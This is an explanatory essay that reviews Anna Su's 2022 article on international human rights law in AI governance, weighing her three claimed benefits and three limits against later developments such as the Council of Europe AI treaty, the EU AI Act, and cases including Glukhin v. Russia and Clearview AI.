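# Anna Su's "The Promise and Perils of International Human Rights Law for AI Governance" (2022)

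## The article and the debate it joined

Anna Su's "The Promise and Perils of International Human Rights Law for AI Governance" is a law article about what international human rights law can add to the voluntary ethics principles that companies, governments and associations have written for artificial intelligence (AI). International human rights law means the treaties, customary rules, courts and United Nations bodies that set out what states owe to people. *Law, Technology and Humans* published the article on 14 November 2022 (volume 4, issue 2). Su concludes that human rights law has a place in governing AI, but that people should turn to it with "tempered expectations".

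Su is an associate professor of law who works on the law and history of international human rights, according to the University of Toronto's *Anna Su* page. She has kept writing on AI, with an article on gender equality in 2025 and another on generative AI and human dignity forthcoming in 2026.

The article began as a lunchtime talk of the same title, which Su gave at the university's Centre for Ethics on 12 February 2020. In the abstract, she described the paper as "largely a mapping exercise". That description still fits the published version, which covers some later events but keeps the same plan. Su surveys and weighs other people's arguments and reports no new data. For instance, she writes that not all AI strategies refer to human rights, but she does not count how many do. The article therefore depends on how well its examples support its claims.

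### What human rights law is

International human rights law is founded on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights of 1948. A declaration is not legally binding, as LSE's *International Human Rights Law* explains, so states put its contents into two treaties in 1966. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights covers rights such as life, equality before the law and freedom of expression. The International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights covers work, social security and education. Both came into force in 1976 and bind the states that have ratified them. Other treaties deal with particular wrongs or groups, such as racial discrimination, torture and the rights of children. According to the United Nations, every member state has ratified at least one of the nine core treaties, and 80 percent have ratified four or more.

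A state that ratifies a human rights treaty takes on duties to respect, protect and fulfil the rights in it. Respecting a right means not interfering with it, so a police force must justify scanning the faces of a crowd. Protecting a right means guarding people against abuse by others, including a private employer whose hiring software discriminates. Fulfilling a right means taking positive steps so that people can exercise it in practice.

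A person with a complaint goes first to the national courts, since national law provides the main protection. If those courts fail, the person may be able to turn to a regional court, such as the European Court of Human Rights, which rules on the European Convention on Human Rights. UN committees also each monitor one treaty, and some can hear individual complaints only against states that have accepted an extra agreement, called an optional protocol. The UN also appoints special rapporteurs, independent experts who investigate a subject and publish reports on it. Su cites several of them.

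Many rights allow exceptions, and much of the courts' work is deciding which exceptions are lawful. Yeung, Howes and Pogrebna (2019), in *AI Governance by Human Rights-Centred Design, Deliberation and Oversight*, illustrate this with the European Convention's article on freedom of expression. A state may restrict expression only through law, only for a purpose the article lists, such as public safety or the rights of others, and only as far as that purpose requires.

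All of this concerns states first, as Su herself says. She treats this as a premise rather than as one of her later objections. For companies, the main text is the United Nations' *Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights* (2011), under which states must protect people against abuse by businesses, companies have a responsibility to respect human rights, and victims should have access to a remedy. The Guiding Principles create no new obligations in international law, so they set an expectation for companies rather than a legal duty.

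### Many statements, little law

The AI that Su set out to discuss had plenty of principles and very few laws of its own. She cites a count of 167 statements on AI ethics as of April 2020. The figure comes from AlgorithmWatch's *AI Ethics Guidelines Global Inventory*, a database that a research and advocacy group last updated in that month, which made the number two and a half years old when her article appeared. (It is also approximate: AlgorithmWatch's own page about the inventory gives 173.)

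The 167 documents in the database include more than corporate promises. Some come from Google, Microsoft and SAP, but others come from the G20, a Vatican academy and a group of carmakers. The database also includes Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, which AlgorithmWatch classes as binding, and at least one document based squarely on human rights law. The count measures how much people were writing about principles for AI, but it is little evidence of what those principles were worth.

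Haas and Gießler's evaluation of the same database, *In the realm of paper tigers* (2020), provides better evidence on that point. They found that only ten of the more than 160 documents had practical enforcement mechanisms. Companies relied heavily on voluntary commitments, while public bodies mostly issued recommendations. The overwhelming majority of the documents came from Europe and the United States. Haas and Gießler even asked whether guidelines that nobody can apply or enforce do more harm than having none.

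Su attributes the shortage of law to many technology companies' preference for regulating themselves, most of them American, and to a belief in both industry and government that law adapts slowly and stifles innovation. She singles out the European Union as the exception. The European Commission had proposed an AI Act in April 2021, but it was still a proposal when she published. It was adopted in 2024, according to Access Now's *Why human rights must be at the core of AI governance* (2024).

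Critics suspected that some of the ethics work was what they call ethics-washing, or adopting the appearance of ethical conduct to deflect criticism or regulation. Su writes that it can take the form of ethics councils, in-house philosophers and funding for research on "fair" machine learning, and she gives Google as her example.

The story is worth telling in a little more detail than she gives it. Project Maven was a contract with the US Defense Department under which Google's AI analysed footage from drones. In April 2018 thousands of Google employees signed a petition against it, and in May dozens resigned. Google decided not to renew the contract. On 7 June its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, published seven principles together with four kinds of AI that the company would not build, which Kelleher (2018), in *Google Makes a Vague Pledge to Limit Work on Artificial Intelligence*, set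 out. Google ruled out:

- technologies likely to cause overall harm, unless the benefits substantially outweighed the risks;
- weapons and other technologies whose principal purpose is to injure people;
- surveillance that violates "internationally accepted norms";
- technologies whose purpose contravenes widely accepted principles of international law and human rights.

Kelleher pointed out that Google had not specified which weapons have injury as their principal purpose, or whose norms counted. Google was already using the vocabulary of human rights law, but it decided for itself what the words meant instead of leaving that to the courts and committees that interpret the law.

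A year later Amnesty International's *Ethical AI principles won't solve a human rights crisis* (2019) continued this criticism. The principles had not stopped Google from developing Project Dragonfly, a censored search engine for China; protests by staff and outside criticism seemed to have done that. On 4 February 2025, Google dropped its pledges on weapons and surveillance, as Fortune's *Google axes its promise not to use AI for weapons or surveillance* (2025) reported. The company could withdraw them simply by posting a new version of its principles. This does not prove that Google was insincere in 2018, and it did give up a Pentagon contract that year.

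### The turn to human rights

Meanwhile, lawyers and campaigners had begun to ask the question that OpenGlobalRights used as a title, *Why do emerging AI guidelines emphasize "ethics" over human rights?* Their best-known response was the Toronto Declaration. Amnesty International and the digital rights group Access Now led the drafting, and Access Now (2018) announced the launch on 16 May 2018, three weeks before Google published its principles.

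The declaration, *Protecting the right to equality and non-discrimination in machine learning systems*, sets out what existing law would require of people who build or use machine learning, the kind of AI that finds patterns in data. It claims no new rights. Under the declaration, states should investigate a system for discrimination before they buy or use it, where possible, and should keep systems that nobody can scrutinise out of high-risk settings. Companies should look for discriminatory outcomes, act to prevent them and publish what they find. If the risk is too high, or they cannot reduce it, they should not deploy the system.

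Technology companies were reluctant to support the declaration. According to Amnesty International, some of their staff joined the drafting session but then shied away from endorsing the declaration in public. One objection was that it "would be used against them to hold them accountable". This is a campaigner's account of unnamed people, so it deserves some caution. If it is accurate, it suggests that companies expected the language of rights to make them more accountable than the language of ethics did.

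Academic work followed. Su credits Lorna McGregor, Daragh Murray and Vivian Ng with one of the early comprehensive attempts to apply human rights law to algorithmic decisions. They proposed human rights law as an organising framework for the design, development and use of algorithms. Yeung and colleagues called AI ethics "an empty vessel" into which anyone, including the technology industry, could pour the content they preferred, and argued that human rights offered the most promising set of standards. According to the abstract of her paper in the Living Library, Nathalie Smuha rebuts critics who find human rights too Western, too individualistic, too narrow or too abstract, then urges her colleagues to move from calling for a human rights approach to building one.

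In 2022, Su wrote of the "ubiquity" of these calls. Yet in January 2023, two months after her article came out, the London policy institute Chatham House complained that discussions of AI governance had "wrongly overlooked" human rights. Both can be right, because human rights lawyers were constantly making the case to each other while many of the people writing AI principles ignored it.

Su accepts much of the case for human rights law, but she thinks few of its supporters had said what a human rights approach would look like in practice. She also thinks they had not shown how to tell whether, and how far, it was an improvement. Her article is mostly about this second problem.

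### What Su covers and what she leaves out

Su begins by dividing the regulation of AI into two levels. The technical level concerns how people build AI, and her example is *Ethically Aligned Design*, a set of principles for designers from the engineers' association IEEE. What she calls the governance level concerns the institutions and settings in which people build and use AI. Her example is a set of AI principles endorsed by 42 governments and issued by the OECD, a group of mostly wealthy countries. She adapts the scheme from Urs Gasser and Virgilio Almeida, combining their separate layers for ethics and for law and society into one.

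Su limits the article to governance and sets aside the technical level, where she places "AI safety" as a matter of how AI is built. She admits that the two levels overlap and that many policy documents address both. Her own argument sometimes moves into technical questions, for example when she says that defined rights would help designers know when an obligation arises. But the article doesn't address whether human rights law could make a model behave as its makers intend.

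Su's view of AI reflects the technology of about 2020. She uses "AI" interchangeably with "algorithmic decision-making", and means systems that help people make particular kinds of decisions, such as how long a prison sentence should be, who gets bail, credit or a job, how much care a welfare recipient receives, or whether a face in a crowd matches one on a list. She considers facial recognition and AI-assisted diagnosis somewhat accurate, but predictions of reoffending or job success closer to dubious. She writes that artificial general intelligence is "still very much in the far future".

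By late 2026, the leading models are general-purpose systems that work as agents and often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. Effects on work have also begun to show. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *AI at Work Is a Global Governance Stress Test* reports, citing Stanford's 2026 AI Index, that employment of software developers aged 22 to 25 has fallen nearly 20 percent since 2024.

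Su mainly asks who must answer for a decision and before which body, so her argument depends less on her forecast than readers might expect. Her examples have dated more than her argument. In most of them, an identifiable authority or company uses a system for one limited purpose, and it is fairly clear whom an injured person would complain about.

She claims three benefits for human rights law:

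1. It can supply authoritative definitions of contested terms such as fairness and equality.
2. It can help states coordinate, and so limit regulatory arbitrage, which means arranging an activity so that it falls under the weakest available rules.
3. It provides a framework for holding both public and private actors accountable.

Against these she sets three limits:

1. Its enforcement is weak.
2. It struggles to bring about structural change, meaning change in the economic and political arrangements that produce a harm, as opposed to redress for one person's injury.
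3. It is open to cooptation, her term for the absorption of human rights law into the practices it should restrain, for example as a compliance checklist.

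## Three things human rights law could add to voluntary AI ethics

### Definitions

AI ethics codes largely name the same principles, including privacy, transparency, accountability and fairness, according to a survey by researchers at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center that Su cites. But the codes agree on little more than the words. Su's example is fairness, for which the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan has counted at least 21 definitions, each reflecting different values. A company that promises fairness can therefore choose a definition its product already meets.

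Su argues that human rights law has narrowed the choice of definitions for terms such as equality and non-discrimination. Advocates, grassroots groups and governments have argued for years over what these terms require, and judges in bodies such as the European Court of Human Rights have given authoritative answers. She thinks this history gives the definitions a legitimacy that a company's code lacks, since companies usually write their codes in-house and barely consult the people affected. Clear definitions should help users as well as designers, because users could hold a company to them.

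Su does not set out a legal test or apply one to a system, so this example is invented. An employer uses a tool to shortlist applicants, and it selects 50 of 100 men but only 30 of 100 women. Nobody set the tool to favor men. Lawyers call this kind of claim indirect discrimination, which means that the same rule applies to everyone but puts one group at a disadvantage.

In Europe, the women would first have to show the disadvantage. A selection rate of 30 percent for women against 50 percent for men would probably be enough. The employer would then have to justify it with a legitimate aim, and hiring people who can do the job is an obvious one. Most of the argument would be about the last step, proportionality, meaning whether the tool predicts who will do good work and whether the employer could have hired about as well with less harm to women. The women could also challenge the employer's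 measure of good work, for instance if it came from managers who had marked women down.

Now suppose that, by the employer's measure, 50 of the men and 30 of the women are suitable for the job. The employer offers to adjust the tool so that it selects 40 of each. These are invented results for the two versions:

| | Original, men | Original, women | Adjusted, men | Adjusted, women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
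| Applicants selected | 50 of 100 | 30 of 100 | 40 of 100 | 40 of 100 |
| Suitable applicants selected | 40 of 50 (80%) | 24 of 30 (80%) | 34 of 50 (68%) | 27 of 30 (90%) |
| Unsuitable applicants selected | 10 of 50 (20%) | 6 of 70 (9%) | 6 of 50 (12%) | 13 of 70 (19%) |

Each version is fair by one definition and unfair by another. The original tool gives suitable men and suitable women the same chance. The adjusted tool selects men and women at the same rate, but a suitable man now has a worse chance than a suitable woman. It also finds 61 suitable people instead of 64. A court might decide that closing the gap justifies this small loss, or that the adjustment wrongs the men who lose out. No human rights treaty specifies which error rate has to be equal.

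The legal test is still useful because it settles who must prove what and rules out some defences, such as the claim that the computer applied the same formula to everyone. A designer could learn from it that a gap of this size will need justifying and that the company should keep evidence, but not which number to equalise. National rules sometimes come closer to specifying this. For example, US federal guidelines of 1978 treated a selection rate below four fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact, and the women's rate here is three fifths of the men's.

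Su's account also contains a tension between flexibility and predictability. The more freedom national courts have to adapt a right, the less a company selling in twenty countries can know in advance about what that right requires. Yet Su praises these rights for being "malleable and flexible", because courts in different places have adapted them, and uses this to answer people who see human rights as a Western imposition.

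Su criticizes vagueness mainly in corporate ethics codes. *Clarifying Human Rights Standards Through Artificial Intelligence Initiatives* (Lane, 2022) gives reasons to criticize it in human rights law as well. Lottie Lane, a lawyer at the University of Groningen, examined 99 laws, policies and guidelines relevant to AI that were available in English and adopted before June 2022. She found that many mentioned human rights but relatively few set concrete standards, and that many remained "decidedly vague". The legally binding ones dealt almost entirely with privacy and data protection. No human rights treaty explicitly mentioned AI, and no international court had yet ruled on it.

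Some of the ethics documents were more detailed than human rights law about how to achieve transparency and accountability. They called for auditing, explainable models and assigning responsibility to particular people. Lane suggests that human rights law could borrow from them. Her Danish example also complicates the contrast between voluntary ethics and binding law. In 2020, partly on the advice of an expert group on data ethics, Denmark changed its law so that large companies had to report on their data ethics policies or explain why they had none.

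Su anticipated part of this objection. She concedes that human rights law may not be detailed enough to satisfy the critics, and claims only that it limits the range of possible meanings "to an intelligible degree". This is convincing for discrimination, where judges have decided many cases and could treat the hiring dispute much like earlier ones. It is less convincing for newer demands, such as explaining a model's output, where a designer in 2022 might have learned more from a good ethics guideline.

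### Coordination

Su's second argument is about rivalry between states. She uses the English investor Ian Hogarth's term "AI nationalism" to describe how states compete to lead in AI and favour their own companies. Vladimir Putin said that whoever leads in AI will rule the world. Emmanuel Macron argued that France must be among the leaders if it wants to defend its own approach to privacy. Competing governments have less reason to agree on common rules, because a strict rule might hold back their own companies. That leaves room for regulatory arbitrage, though Su gives little evidence of this danger and names no company that moved its AI work to escape a rule.

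Ethics codes do little to help, partly because so few countries took part in writing them. Su cites a study of guidelines from around the world that found African and Latin American countries were not represented. She considers it unconscionable to exclude people who may suffer much of the harm and have less access to remedies.

Su instead proposes treating human rights law as a "meta-framework", a shared set of standards to which more detailed rules must conform. Governments and industries would still write separate rules for, say, facial recognition and medical diagnosis, but they would start from the same rights and case law. She connects this with digital constitutionalism, the effort to set out rights and limits on power in the digital sphere. She expects the meta-framework to solve the arbitrage problem only partly.

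Since Su's paper was published, governments have tried something close to this. The Council of Europe, a 46-member human rights organisation separate from the European Union, opened an AI treaty for signature in Vilnius on 5 September 2024. The treaty requires states to keep the use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law (Council of Europe, 2024). Countries outside Europe can join, and the United States, Canada, Japan, Israel and Uruguay have signed.

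Few governments have gone beyond signing. In late October 2026, the Dutch government's treaty database, Overheid.nl's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, listed 21 signatories and one ratification, by the European Union on 15 May 2026. According to Stoyanova's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the treaty needs five ratifications to enter into force, including three by Council of Europe member states. The EU is not a member state, so all three were still missing. The list of signatories also falls short of the wider representation Su hoped for. Uruguay is the only Latin American country on it, and neither China nor any African country has signed.

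The treaty's treatment of companies is a bigger problem for the argument about arbitrage. Governments must apply the treaty to public authorities and to companies acting on their behalf. For all other companies, each government chooses between applying the treaty's principles and taking "other appropriate measures". Even voluntary measures can count as appropriate, according to the treaty's explanatory report. Vladislava Stoyanova, a law professor at Lund University, reports that the first drafts covered AI activities by both public and private bodies and gave people specific rights, such as a right to human review. The negotiators removed both provisions in the July 2023 draft.

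PACE, the Council of Europe's parliamentary assembly, had always wanted the treaty to cover private companies. Campaigners blamed the United States and other non-members for weakening the text, but the negotiations were confidential, and Stoyanova thinks any one state's influence is hard to document. The governments had their own reasons to prefer a loose "framework" treaty, including the expectation that more of them would join.

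So far, three parties have declared how they will deal with companies. Norway will apply the treaty's principles to them, the EU will do so through its AI Act, and Ukraine has chosen other measures. This is a common framework with room for local approaches, much as Su wanted. But the treaty thereby permits the differences between countries' rules for companies that make arbitrage possible. *Understanding the Scope of the Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI* (2024), an analysis on the international law blog Opinio Juris, argues that the rule on companies is unclear and could make the law less predictable.

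The treaty's exemptions are also wide. It does not cover national defence, nor does it cover research on systems not yet available for use, unless testing could interfere with people's rights. States need not apply it to AI that protects their national security interests, though they are still expected to follow international human rights law. A government that uses AI for surveillance therefore remains bound by the human rights treaties it has ratified, but it may gain no new duties from this one.

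The EU's AI Act is much stronger on companies. As the law firm Cooley explains in *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* (2026), it directly binds private providers and users of AI, including foreign companies that put AI on the EU market. A company that still wants European customers therefore cannot escape the Act by moving its headquarters.

However, many of the important duties do not apply yet. An amending law in force since 27 July 2026 postponed the rules for the main list of high-risk uses to 2 December 2027, according to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a guide from Slovenia's communications regulator, AKOS. Those uses include employment, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *AI Act*, published when negotiators reached the deal, so the employer in the hiring example would have another year before the high-risk rules applied. The stated reason for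 the delay was that standards and support measures were not ready. The same law added bans on AI systems that make intimate images of people without their consent or generate child sexual abuse material.

The AI Act supports part of Su's case, because a shared commitment to fundamental rights shaped a law that covers 27 countries. But the Act's influence abroad comes from the size of the European market, and international human rights law alone gives nobody the power to keep a product out of a market.

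The political philosopher Mathias Risse argues in *A Commentary on Why Global AI Governance is Failing Human Rights* that AI regulation serves human rights only where a government can in practice enforce rules on the main developers, has a large share of the technology within its jurisdiction, and has a commitment to rights that constrains both the state and the market. He thinks that China, the United States and the EU each meet at most two of these conditions. The United States has the technology but weak and fragmented governance, while the EU has the commitment but builds few of the leading models.

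China is the hardest case for Su. It has plenty of regulation, including a 2021 personal information law whose text resembles the EU's. Risse argues that such laws restrain companies but leave the state's access to data without meaningful independent oversight. In Xinjiang, the authorities have used facial recognition and predictive policing to monitor and detain Uyghurs. In his view, strong regulation without a commitment to rights makes repression more effective.

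Su found it "telling" that China's first national statement on AI ethics mentioned respect for human rights. If Risse is right, a government's use of this shared vocabulary shows very little about what it will do. Although Risse writes that all three powers have ratified human rights law, China has never ratified the covenant on civil and political rights, and the United States has never ratified the one on economic, social and cultural rights. The two leading AI powers have therefore not accepted the same basic set of obligations.

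Governments that already want to protect rights can still use a common framework to align their rules, and campaigners can use it to criticise other governments. But these uses don't prevent arbitrage, which would require the states with the most to gain from weak rules to give them up.

### Accountability

Su's third argument starts from the fact that states do not control AI development the way they controlled nuclear technology. In the United States, Britain and Canada, private companies lead it. In China, companies and the state work more closely together, and corporate and research ties cross borders. For example, SenseTime, which had a research partnership with MIT, owned 49 percent of SenseNets, a Chinese facial recognition company that contributed to the surveillance of Xinjiang. An approach that covered only governments, or only companies, would miss much of this arrangement.

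Ethics codes cover companies, but each company decides what its code says and whether to keep it, as Google showed when it dropped its pledges on weapons and surveillance. Su therefore turns to the UN Guiding Principles, the non-binding standard on business and human rights. Under these principles, a company should avoid causing or contributing to harm. It should also try to prevent harm directly linked to its products through its business relationships, even if it did not contribute to that harm. In the hiring example, the tool's vendor could not excuse itself just by blaming the employer who used it.

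Su admits that much of what companies do under the Guiding Principles is voluntary, so the Principles share the ethics codes' main weakness, which is enforcement. The advantage of the Principles is that a company cannot rewrite them when they become inconvenient. Lane adds that they give AI companies only limited practical guidance because they apply to every kind of business.

Su mentions two efforts to go further. One is a binding treaty on business and human rights, which would make multinational companies directly liable for violations. A UN working group began work on it in 2014 and published a third revised draft in August 2021. In 2022, Lane called an adopted treaty "a fairly distant prospect". The other is the Hague Rules on Business and Human Rights Arbitration, under which private arbitrators settle such disputes. Arbitration normally requires both sides to consent, and a rejected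 job applicant is unlikely to have any agreement with the company that made the hiring software. By the time Su published, neither effort had given people a dependable way to hold an AI company to account.

Su's example of good corporate practice is Cisco, which makes networking equipment. Its human rights statement lists the effects of AI under specific provisions of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. Cisco notes, for instance, that AI can help companies find hate speech and images of child exploitation but can also threaten freedom of expression, and it describes steps to reduce the risks. Su takes this as evidence that corporate ethics and human rights law can reinforce each other. The statement better supports her argument about definitions, because outsiders can compare Cisco's promises with a text that Cisco did not write. The statement is still voluntary, and Cisco could withdraw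 it.

When Su compares human rights law with corporate ethics, she writes that human rights law is superior, but specifies that she means "a domestic legal regime that is informed by IHRL" (international human rights law). Her abstract makes a different claim, that human rights law itself provides the framework for legal accountability. The claim about domestic law is much easier to defend, because a country's own law can bind companies directly, and its courts and regulators can order them to stop or to pay.

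The comparison is somewhat uneven, though, because almost any binding law gives an injured person more than a voluntary code does, whether or not it was inspired by human rights. To support her larger argument, Su would need to show what human rights law adds to the domestic laws a country might have passed anyway.

Human rights law plausibly gives governments a reason to legislate, because it requires them to protect people from abuse by others. In 2020, the UN Committee on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights told states to create legal frameworks that require private actors to carry out human rights due diligence, which means looking for harm to people's rights and dealing with it. Human rights law could also guide judges who have to interpret a vague statute and give critics a standard for judging a national law that is too weak. Su describes an arrangement in which an international agreement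 states the principles and a law enforced by regulators applies them to companies. The EU's promise to carry out the Council of Europe treaty through the AI Act is an example.

Lane's survey suggests that this was still uncommon in 2022. She found few direct references to human rights in national AI laws outside privacy and data protection. Binding national measures focused more on outcomes than on whether a standard came from ethics or human rights. Governments therefore still had to build most of Su's preferred regime, and people in countries that did not build it would have to rely on international law alone.

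## Where human rights law falls short: enforcement, structural causes and box-ticking

### Enforcement

Su's first objection to human rights law is that people often have nowhere to enforce it. Companies' duties are mostly voluntary, and she expects companies to put commercial interests first when these conflict with their duties. States have binding duties, but Su writes that international enforcement is "nonexistent" beyond the ability to stigmatise. She adds that regional systems such as Europe's might do better.

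The law's focus on states makes this harder for anyone harmed by a company's product. Qandeel (2024) explains in *Facial recognition technology* that a state is generally responsible for a human rights abuse only if the abuse is attributable to it, though it may be responsible for failing to prevent, investigate or redress one. The injured person's claim under international law is therefore usually against a government, for what it failed to do about the company.

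That is little help when the government is the company's customer. Su's example is SenseNets, a facial recognition company that contributed to the surveillance of Xinjiang. The Chinese government had a duty to protect Uyghurs from SenseNets, but it was using the company's technology. China belongs to no regional human rights court and has not agreed to let UN committees hear individual complaints. Su sees no clear remedy besides turning public opinion against the practice. She expects similar problems for refugees who face automated border controls, and for welfare claimants in poorer countries that adopt digital identity systems with the World Bank's encouragement.

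Su calls domestic litigation the most familiar remedy and gives the *Ledgerwood* case from Arkansas as her American example. Since 2016 the state's Department of Human Services had used an algorithm to decide how many hours of help disabled people got at home with tasks such as dressing and bathing. Nurses had previously made these assessments. The programme served about 8,800 people, according to the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *Judge* (2018). The plaintiffs, who had profound physical disabilities, said the change had cut their hours by an average of 43 percent, according to Justia's summary of *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood*.

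They won, but on narrow grounds. On 14 May 2018 Judge Wendell Griffen ruled that the department had not given the public adequate notice of its rule, and barred it from using the algorithm until it had. That week the department issued an emergency rule that allowed the algorithm without public notice, the Associated Press (2018) reported. Griffen suspended this rule too and held the department in contempt, though the Arkansas Supreme Court later overturned the contempt finding by five votes to two. The department then adopted a new rule through the proper procedure, and the lower court lifted the ban. In April 2019 the Supreme Court dismissed the department's appeal because there was nothing left to decide, Justice Womack (2019) wrote in the court's opinion.

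The court that stopped the algorithm was a state court, and the patients were living in their own homes, not a federal court and "a disabled home" as Su writes. More importantly, she leaves out why the patients won. The ban rested on Arkansas's public notice rules, so the case shows that domestic law can stop an algorithm for a while, but not that human rights law can.

Her British example, the 2020 *Bridges* case, fits better. The Court of Appeal ruled that South Wales Police had violated human rights and data protection law by scanning crowds with facial recognition, partly because officers had too much discretion over whom to look for and where. The court could apply the European Convention on Human Rights because Parliament had given it effect in UK law. The police could still use the technology under tighter rules.

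Less than eight months after Su's article came out, the European Court of Human Rights ruled on facial recognition in *Glukhin v. Russia* (2023). In August 2019 Nikolay Glukhin rode the Moscow metro with a life-size cardboard figure of an arrested activist holding a banner against the activist's prosecution. Police found photographs and a video of him on the messaging service Telegram and identified him in less than two days. A week after the protest they arrested him in the metro and, by his account, told him that its facial recognition cameras had found him. A Moscow court fined him 20,000 roubles (about 283 euros) for not giving notice of a demonstration with a "quickly (de)assembled object".

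Glukhin could not prove how the police had found him, because Russian law did not require them to record their use of facial recognition. The European Court accepted that they had used it, since nothing else explained how quickly they identified him and the government did not deny it. It found no "pressing social need" to use such an intrusive tool against a peaceful protester accused of a minor offence. The Court held that Russia had violated his rights to private life and freedom of expression, and awarded him 9,800 euros in damages and 6,400 euros in costs.

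There is no sign that Russia has obeyed the judgment. The Council of Europe expelled Russia in March 2022, but Russia must still carry out judgments about events before 16 September of that year. In December 2024, the Council of Europe's *Table of cases and groups of cases concerning the Russian Federation* (2024) recorded no information from Russia about the case. According to The Moscow Times' *Moscow Using Facial Recognition to Detain Men Challenging Military Conscription* (2025), a Russian rights group said in October 2025 that Moscow police were using facial recognition to detain men who had appealed against conscription. One was a 19-year-old whom police picked up in the metro.

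Russia is an extreme case. In March 2026, the Council of Europe's *Information relating to payment awaited or information received incomplete* listed 2,913 cases in which it lacked full information about whether a state had paid the compensation it owed. Russia accounted for 1,792 and the United Kingdom for one. The figures cover payment, not changes in the law, but they suggest that the Court's judgments mainly influence governments that want to stay in the system. Su was right that a regional court can do better than the UN bodies, but the people who most need an outside court often live under governments that are willing to ignore one.

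### Structural change

Su thinks that even if every government obeyed every judgment, human rights law would struggle to address the causes of many AI harms. It compensates individuals but leaves in place the economic and political arrangements that injured them. She cites the historian Samuel Moyn, who calls human rights a "powerless companion" to the growing gap between rich and poor.

Su gives two examples from AI. In a case like *Bridges*, the right to private life can protect a person from the police, but it doesn't address the trade in personal data that has helped make facial recognition so common. (Su cites this right as "Section 8" of the European Court of Human Rights, but it is Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights.) A person who challenges an automated welfare system may win back a benefit without anyone questioning the policy behind the system. This second example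 draws on a 2019 report on digital welfare by Philip Alston, then the UN special rapporteur on extreme poverty. Su also cites Barrie Sander, who argues in the context of social media that human rights law tends to treat people as abstract individuals and to neglect how much more power the companies have.

Litigation may even favour people who are already better off. Su cites studies finding that enforcing social rights in the global South tended to benefit middle- and upper-class groups rather than the poor. This could easily happen with AI, since suing takes money and knowledge, but she offers no evidence that it has.

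The Arkansas case supports Su's second objection better than she realised. The judge could make the department announce its rule properly, but he did not decide how much care the state owed disabled people. Once the department followed the procedure, it could set the hours of care by a new rule.

The European Court also ruled narrowly in *Glukhin*, considering only whether the police were justified in processing one man's data and declining to decide whether facial recognition could be justified in general. By 2022, more than 220,000 cameras in Moscow had live facial recognition. In *Glukhin v. Russia*, Cocito (2024) points out that the Court called the technology highly intrusive but did not find it inconsistent with fundamental rights. Still, the Court said any use of facial recognition needs detailed rules and strong safeguards against abuse, and other governments can expect it to hold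 them to the same standard.

Human rights bodies can also demand more than compensation. In 2025 the committee of governments that supervises the Court's judgments looked at 82 judgments against Russia about police surveillance, searches and entrapment. It urged Russia to repeal or amend several laws, including the one on police investigations, according to the Council of Europe's annual report. Russia is unlikely to do so, but a government that complied would have to change its rules for everyone.

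Su makes a similar point when she answers the structural critics. She notes that European Court rulings on the right to life and on torture have required states to change their institutions. This is her best evidence, but she gives it one sentence and spends longer on Canada's action against Clearview AI, an American company that collected people's photographs from the internet and marketed a facial recognition service to police.

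Canada's federal privacy commissioner and three provincial authorities found that Clearview had carried out mass surveillance of Canadians. The company argued that Canadian law did not apply to it and that it needed no consent because the photographs were public. The regulators rejected both arguments. (They published these findings in February 2021. Su's date, December 2021, is when the provincial authorities issued binding orders.)

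Su takes this to show that human rights law can deal with more than individual rights. But the regulators applied Canadian privacy statutes, so the ruling is weak evidence about international human rights law unless Su can show that it shaped the statutes or how the regulators read them. The ruling does show that a regulator can examine a company's whole business, whereas a court usually hears one person's complaint.

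Later Canadian rulings on Clearview have been mixed. British Columbia's Supreme Court upheld that province's order in December 2024. In May 2025, however, an Alberta judge found that the province's privacy law restricted the use of publicly available information so broadly that it violated freedom of expression. Clearview had used a fundamental right to attack a law that protected people from companies like Clearview. (That right came from Canada's constitution, so this ruling is no better a test of international law than the original one.)

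In any case, Moyn has a larger change in mind than better surveillance laws. None of these rulings changed the balance of money or power between technology companies and the people whose data they use. Human rights law can change the rules that police forces and other institutions follow when a government cooperates, but there is much less reason to expect it to change who profits from AI.

### Cooptation

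Su's third objection is that companies and governments can reduce human rights law to paperwork. They usually do this through the human rights impact assessment, a structured study of how a product or operation affects people's rights, often commissioned by the company under study. Su grants that these assessments can identify risks before anyone uses a system and can record the reasons for building it. But she worries that a company can later use that record to "push back against claims of unfair harm".

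The invented hiring tool that selected 50 of 100 men and 30 of 100 women shows how this could happen:

1. The employer chooses a measure. It asks whether suitable men and suitable women have the same chance of selection, which they do, at 80 percent each.
2. It pays an auditor to check the tool against that measure.
3. The auditor confirms the figures, and the employer files a report stating that the tool passed.
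4. A rejected woman complains of discrimination, and the employer responds with the report.

Everything in the report is true, but the auditor never considered the gap between 50 and 30 percent, or whether managers had marked women down in the data that defined "suitable". The woman now has to argue against an expert as well as the employer.

Su's example from the technology industry is Facebook in Myanmar. After UN investigators concluded that the company had played a "determining role" in stirring up hatred against the Rohingya minority, Facebook commissioned an outside assessment. According to Su, the assessment "predictably" cleared Facebook of causing or contributing to human rights abuses there. That is hard to reconcile with Facebook's own summary of the assessment in November 2018, which said that the company had not been doing enough to prevent people from using its platform to incite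 violence. Su makes a stronger case when she cites Mark Latonero and Aaina Agarwal, who found that the assessment did not adequately examine the most important effects of Facebook's presence and product. They still thought such assessments were worth doing if they covered social as well as technical factors.

Su's other example is Nevsun Resources, a Canadian mining company whose human rights policy incorporated the UN Guiding Principles. In 2015 an external auditor assessed its Bisha mine and called the risk of child labour there "remote". Su puts the mine in Ethiopia, but it is in Eritrea, as the title of the assessment in her footnote indicates. Eritrean workers sued Nevsun in Canada, alleging torture, and in 2020 Canada's Supreme Court rejected the company's argument that they should sue in Eritrea. Su uses the case to suggest that assessments can be lip service. But a finding about child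 labour does not contradict an allegation of torture. She would need to show what the auditor concluded, or failed to ask, about the treatment of adult workers.

The case is also evidence against her objection, because Nevsun had a policy and an assessment and still ended up in court. The Supreme Court let the workers argue that the company had violated customary international law, the unwritten rules that states accept as binding. This was an unusually direct use of international law against a company, although the court did not decide whether the abuse had happened, and the parties settled later that year. Neither of Su's examples shows a company defeating a complaint by producing its assessment.

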